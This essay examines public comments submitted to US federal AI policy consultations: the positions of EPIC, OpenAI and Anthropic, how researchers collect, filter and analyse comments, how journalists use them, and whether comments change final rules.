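In its September request on regulatory reform, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025) asked about rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) rejected the premise and asked the office to withdraw the request. It said the government had asked which protections to remove but not which ones people still needed, even though AI was already producing biased or inaccurate decisions in housing, employment and health care.

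EPIC also made an argument that might appeal to businesses. If the government removed rules, companies that had spent money on complying with them would lose out to competitors that had taken shortcuts. This argument is stronger for rules that prevent harm than for rules that add cost without protecting anyone. The word "unnecessarily" nominally limited the request to the second kind.

OpenAI replied on 27 October, the deadline. Its letter, again signed by Lehane (2025), went to the office's director and dealt with the same subject, but did not cite the docket. Most of it was about electricity. Lehane wanted the country to add 100 gigawatts of generating capacity a year, about twice what it had added in 2024, and asked for faster environmental reviews and permits.

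Lehane also gave examples of rules that could obstruct safety work. Sharing information about chemical or biological risks with foreign staff can legally count as an export, so a company may need a licence before testing whether its model is dangerous. Testing a model's safeguards against child sexual abuse material may expose the testers to prosecution. He asked for export authorisations for vetted staff, and for legal immunity for child safety tests that follow approved procedures.

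These examples answer part of EPIC's objection, because they show that a rule written to protect people can get in the way of protecting them from AI. They do not justify the rest of OpenAI's list, such as faster permits for data centres, which would have to be judged on its own merits. Rejecting the question also had a drawback for EPIC, because its comment gave the office a general case for regulation but did not defend particular rules that companies wanted to change.

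### How Anthropic's and OpenAI's requests changed

The main request common to Anthropic's filings of March 2025 and March 2026 is for a government body that can test AI models. In 2025 Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute. A year later it told the institute, by then renamed CAISI, that CAISI had tested several Claude models under a voluntary agreement before their release, and that this had "materially improved what we ship". It also asked for more investment in realistic test environments that different companies could reuse.

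Anthropic also asked for more information sharing in both years. In 2025 it wanted AI companies and intelligence agencies to exchange warnings about foreign threats. In 2026 it wanted NIST to collect and spread good security practices and to encourage companies to publish data on how people use agents.

Anthropic's 2026 filing omits several of its 2025 requests, including tighter chip controls, 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 and wider government use of AI. This is most likely because OSTP had asked for priorities across all of AI policy, whereas CAISI asked about the security of agents. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, published after the White House released the plan, had also repeated the company's support for strict export controls and called for standards on transparency in AI development.

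The question does not so easily explain why Anthropic stopped mentioning compulsory testing, since Mallah asked for mandatory measures in the same docket and Anthropic could have too. But Anthropic's 2025 proposal concerned critical national security risks, while in 2026 it objected to the government dictating how companies design agents. A company can consistently hold both positions. Anthropic also accepted in 2026 that regulators might include "measurement expectations" in their rules where appropriate. It sounded more wary of regulation that year, but the two filings are not enough to show that it had changed its mind.

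OpenAI's two letters of 2025 are easier to compare because both went to the same office within eight months. In both, Lehane offered voluntary cooperation on testing in return for protection from state laws on advanced models. In October he named CAISI as the partner and softened his criticism of the states, saying they could usefully experiment with policies on child safety, AI education and job training.

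OpenAI's response to OSTP's new question dropped the plan for three tiers of countries, which made sense after the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the rule it was based on. The response also left out copyright, even though the question covered federal statutes. OpenAI may have seen little reason to list copyright among the laws that stood in its way, since its position in March was that existing fair use law already protected AI training.

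## How do researchers and journalists analyse the comments, and what have they found?

A person can carefully read a few dozen filings, as the Technology Policy Institute's reviewers did with the docket on AI agents. Researchers comparing thousands need software, and they must decide which comments to keep before analysing them. Tran and colleagues discarded about four-fifths of the AI comments they collected.

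### Collecting and sorting the comments

Researchers usually start with the Federal Register, which carries notices even when an agency takes comments outside Regulations.gov. Tran and colleagues searched it for eight terms, including "artificial intelligence", "frontier model" and "large language model", and got 208 results. After reading the opening part of the notices, they kept 40 dockets. They left out dockets that had led to no government response, so the study can't show how often agencies ask for comments on AI and then do nothing.

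Researchers then download the comments. Regulations.gov has an application programming interface (API), which lets software request comments along with details such as the commenter's name and organisation. Spangher and colleagues found that the API was incomplete, and that it was slow because the site limits how many requests a user can make. They used the site's bulk download page instead, where a person occasionally had to solve a puzzle to prove they were human.

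Researchers then convert PDFs and other files into plain text, which can lose a lot of material. Spangher and colleagues got usable text from 95% of the comments sent to NTIA but only 43% of those sent to NIST (31,024 of 72,271). Most of the lost records were stubs or had only an attachment that the software could not read. Some of the most detailed comments may therefore be missing, because they usually come as PDFs. The NIST figure covers every subject on which the agency took comments, so the loss on its AI dockets could be higher or lower.

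Tran and colleagues next looked for duplicates to remove, first identical texts within each docket and then pairs that were more than 90% similar. In one pair, a film artist and the owner of a small animation business complained in nearly the same words that OpenAI and Google had trained AI systems on people's work without consent. They were probably two people adapting the same template. Dropping one of the letters makes sense in a study of arguments, but it would make a count of commenters too low.

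Mass comment campaigns can greatly affect such counts. Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical texts among 10.8 million comments from Regulations.gov. The 424 groups with at least 1,000 copies each accounted for 20.3% of all the comments. The largest contained 98,422 copies of a comment on a 2017 review of national monuments. If researchers count each group once, a campaign with 50,000 supporters has the same weight as a single letter, so it is best to report both the number of comments and the number of groups. The software Spangher and colleagues used misses campaigns that reword each letter, which language models make easy. Nobody can measure campaigns from the posted responses to the AI Action Plan, because NITRD removed the duplicates first.

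Tran and colleagues took commenters' names and affiliations from the API or the comments themselves. They then used a language model to assign each organisation an industry code, and used these codes to sort commenters into businesses, trade associations and coalitions, civil society groups, universities, government bodies and individuals. The model assigned the right code in 84 of 100 test cases. The researchers kept only the codes the model assigned with the highest confidence.

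Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, mapped the views of different groups with topic modelling, which finds words that tend to appear together. Tran and colleagues studied the evidence commenters offered by having a language model extract every citation and the sentence around it.

Finally, researchers check a sample by hand. Tran and colleagues marked the citations in 101 comments and compared the results with the model's. The model had found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on the format, and about 80% of what it extracted was correct. The researchers also checked 623 cases in which a model had identified the type of source, and 620 were correct. Errors of this size are unlikely to explain a twofold difference between groups unless the model did much worse on one group's comments.

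### Whose comments drop out

Tran and colleagues began with 13,698 comments and dropped 10,452 because they were less than two pages long. Other filters removed 582 more, including duplicates and files without readable text, which left 2,664 comments.

Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of the short comments. The researchers had no information on who wrote the other 2,125, but half were no longer than 113 words. After filtering, businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments.

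The two-page minimum is reasonable for a study of citations, since people rarely cite research in a single paragraph. It would be a poor choice for a study of what worries the public, because it would exclude short comments, such as five sentences from an illustrator about losing work to AI.

### What evidence commenters offer

In comments of equal length, universities included 2.40 times as many citations as businesses, civil society groups 2.32 times as many, and trade associations and coalitions 1.67 times as many, while individuals included fewer than businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research papers as businesses, which mainly cited websites.

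Preprints, papers released before peer review, received 41.9% of the citations to research. Different types of commenter cited preprints at similar rates after the researchers adjusted for comment length and the habits of particular organisations. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference.

Many organisations cited their own work, but a few did it much more than the rest. Of 779 commenters, 38 made 54.8% of all the self-citations. These were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions. Businesses were not reliably more likely than other groups to cite themselves.

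Tran and colleagues looked for signs of "information capture", in which companies gain control over regulators by supplying large amounts of technical material, and found little in the comments alone. But a citation count is a rough measure of information, because a company can describe its own test results without citing anything. Companies can also leave some of the citing to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at 3.33 times the rate of businesses. The researchers did not examine how commenters used their citations or whether officials took notice of them.

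### Two readings of what people asked for

The Institute for Progress (IFP) was more interested in the comments' proposals than in their evidence. Its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) introduced a searchable database of the 10,068 posted responses on the AI Action Plan. About 93% came from individuals, nearly all writing about copyright, and IFP judged over 90% of those responses to be extremely short and without substance.

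IFP identified 721 responses from organisations and used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from them. Infrastructure was among the most common topics, with 1,129 recommendations, compared with 605 on gathering evidence of AI's risks and 194 on export controls. These figures count recommendations, so they don't measure how many organisations supported a policy. An organisation that made 20 proposals counts 20 times as much as one that made a single proposal. IFP's article gives no error rate for the extraction.

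IFP reported that developers of the most advanced models tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks, though Anthropic's response included its own test results on biological weapons. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), who combined close reading with language-processing software, called the private sector "far from monolithic" but found broad support among companies for American leadership and light regulation. Civil society groups put more emphasis on reducing risks and on accountability.

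Imbue's *Where are the good policy ideas?* analyses the comments NTIA received in its 2023 round on AI accountability. Imbue, an AI company that had filed its own comment, downloaded the docket in bulk and removed duplicates, throwaway remarks and deleted entries, leaving about 1,450 comments. By its count, they came from 1,262 individuals, 76 non-profits, 52 corporations, 31 industry groups, 27 academic groups, a congressman and a Senate committee.

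Corporations and industry groups generally wanted to regulate themselves, while non-profits and academics wanted enforceable legal standards. Imbue also described "risk-based" regulation as close to a consensus among corporations. Twenty of the 52 used that exact phrase, and of those only Imbue opposed the idea. It said others had supported the approach in different words but did not say how many, so "consensus" may be too strong. Imbue had an interest in the question because it was arguing that companies should be liable for the harm their products cause.

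Imbue found that the individual comments were overwhelmingly negative and mentioned job loss and copyright much more often than discrimination or uncontrollable AI. It took these comments more seriously than IFP took the ones it read two years later, when IFP was looking for policy ideas and found few. Imbue thought most of the comments expressed genuine and often specific worries, and suggested using them to test whether a proposed policy dealt with real harms.

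### How journalists use the comments

Reporters have less time than researchers and usually work from a handful of filings by well-known organisations. Tech Brew (2025) compared what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wanted from the AI Action Plan. It published the story on 1 April, weeks before the government released the responses, so it must have relied on copies from the companies. It noted that all three companies presented their proposals as matters of national security, and that OpenAI used the word "freedom" 22 times in 15 pages. The story also listed priorities the administration had already announced, such as sparing businesses burdensome requirements, which helps readers see where a company was telling the White House what it wanted to hear.

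After the official release, Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* focused on support for open-source AI, quoting the Open Source Initiative, the Federation of American Scientists, an MIT laboratory, IBM and OpenAI. IFP classed only 156 of its 4,784 recommendations under that topic, so readers of the article could easily overestimate its prominence in the comments. The headline also simplifies what some respondents said. The MIT laboratory wanted to keep a mix of open and proprietary systems, and OpenAI called the choice between them a false one.

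NTIA recommended monitoring the risks of open models without restricting them for now. The same article incorrectly says NTIA told President Biden in 2024 that general-purpose AI models should publish their weights.

### Whether comments change rules

Spangher and colleagues built a data set called DOCKET to trace what happens to commenters' arguments. It combines the 42.3 million comments they collected with 22,400 final rules, and it covers all subjects. Language models divided the proposed and final rules into provisions, each a single instruction such as a ban or a duty to report, and divided the comments into separate claims. Search software then looked for claims and provisions with similar meanings, a smaller model discarded unlikely pairs, and a language model judged the remaining pairs. The researchers used a similar process to link comments to the agencies' published responses.

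They tested the method on the FCC's 2017 proceeding on internet regulation, in which the agency had cited individual comments by number. The software recovered 88% of about 1,200 known matches. In a more limited hand check described in the paper's appendix, one annotator reviewed 104 of the models' labels and agreed with 97. The annotator could see each label while deciding, which makes agreement more likely.

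When agencies responded to a comment, they agreed with it in 25% of cases, partly agreed in 11%, disagreed in 35% and took no clear position in the rest.

To see whether agencies adopted commenters' wording, the researchers sampled 1,000 pairs, each made up of a comment and a provision that had changed since the proposal. The final rule used the commenter's language in 10.8% of cases where the agency had modified a provision and 26% where it had added one. The agency addressed the commenter's point in its own words in another 11.8% and 32% of cases, respectively. These rates leave out unchanged provisions, which were more than six times as common as modified ones, so the average comment had a smaller chance of getting its words into a rule.

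Similar wording also doesn't prove that a comment caused a change. In one of the paper's strongest examples, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed restricting an area of airspace. A commenter wrote that the restriction would be active less than 36 days a year, and the final rule added a limit of 36 days a year. But the commenter was describing the agency's plan and arguing for a temporary restriction instead. The commenter and the agency may both have taken the number from the same earlier document. In other cases, an agency might have already been planning the change or have heard the same suggestion in a meeting.

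Some evidence suggests that comments influence agencies. Agencies used a commenter's wording 74% of the time when they said they agreed with the comment, and 2.6% of the time when they said they disagreed. We would expect this if comments persuaded officials, but officials would also agree with commenters who asked for something the agency already intended to do.

The method compares a proposed rule with a final rule, so it can't measure influence in most of the AI comment rounds, which were requests for information. DOCKET has usable text for nearly all of the comments NTIA received but links none of them to a provision in a final rule.

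Researchers also disagree about how much agencies change their proposals. In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, Leahey argues for counting individual instructions instead of whole documents. Spangher and colleagues extracted provisions with Leahey's prompts but found that 57% survived. Their figure includes provisions that the agency modified, which may explain part of the difference.

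Alexander Love is more sceptical that comments influence rules in *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026). According to Tran and colleagues, Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that citing a comment helps an agency defend its rule in court while keeping the policy it wanted. Commenters may also have court in mind. In *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, Holm and Goodwin (2025) describe research in which organised groups sent massive comments that seemed designed for "packing the record" before a lawsuit.

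In Love's result, two-thirds of citations came without a change, so about one-third came with one. That is close to the figure in DOCKET, where agencies fully or partly agreed with 36% of the comments they answered. The two figures measure different things, since an agency can agree with a comment that supports its proposal and change nothing. But both suggest that a reply from an agency is a poor sign that the commenter got what they asked for.

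Where there is no rule, researchers have to look for signs of influence in whatever the government published afterwards. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) did this for AI consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia. The American case was NTIA's consultation on open model weights, which *Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025) also examined.

Aaronson and Moreno counted 326 comments in the United States, 510 in Australia and 73 in Colombia. They concluded that none of the governments had reached a broad section of the public, noting that less than 1% of each population had responded. That standard is unrealistic, as NTIA would have needed more than 3 million comments on a technical question about model weights. Their criticism of the notice itself is more persuasive. NTIA asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few.

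They also found that none of the three governments had responded properly to the comments. NTIA's report did not show how the comments had influenced it. Colombia published its final plan six days after comments closed, without changing the draft's structure or content. Australia did better, publishing an account of the comments and its planned response, which included setting up a temporary expert group to design AI safeguards.

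The verdict on Australia seems harsh, because Aaronson and Moreno themselves say that public comments influenced the creation of the expert group. For the United States, they showed only that NTIA left no clear record of using the comments, not that it ignored them. NTIA had been more open a few months earlier in its accountability report, which cited individual comments.
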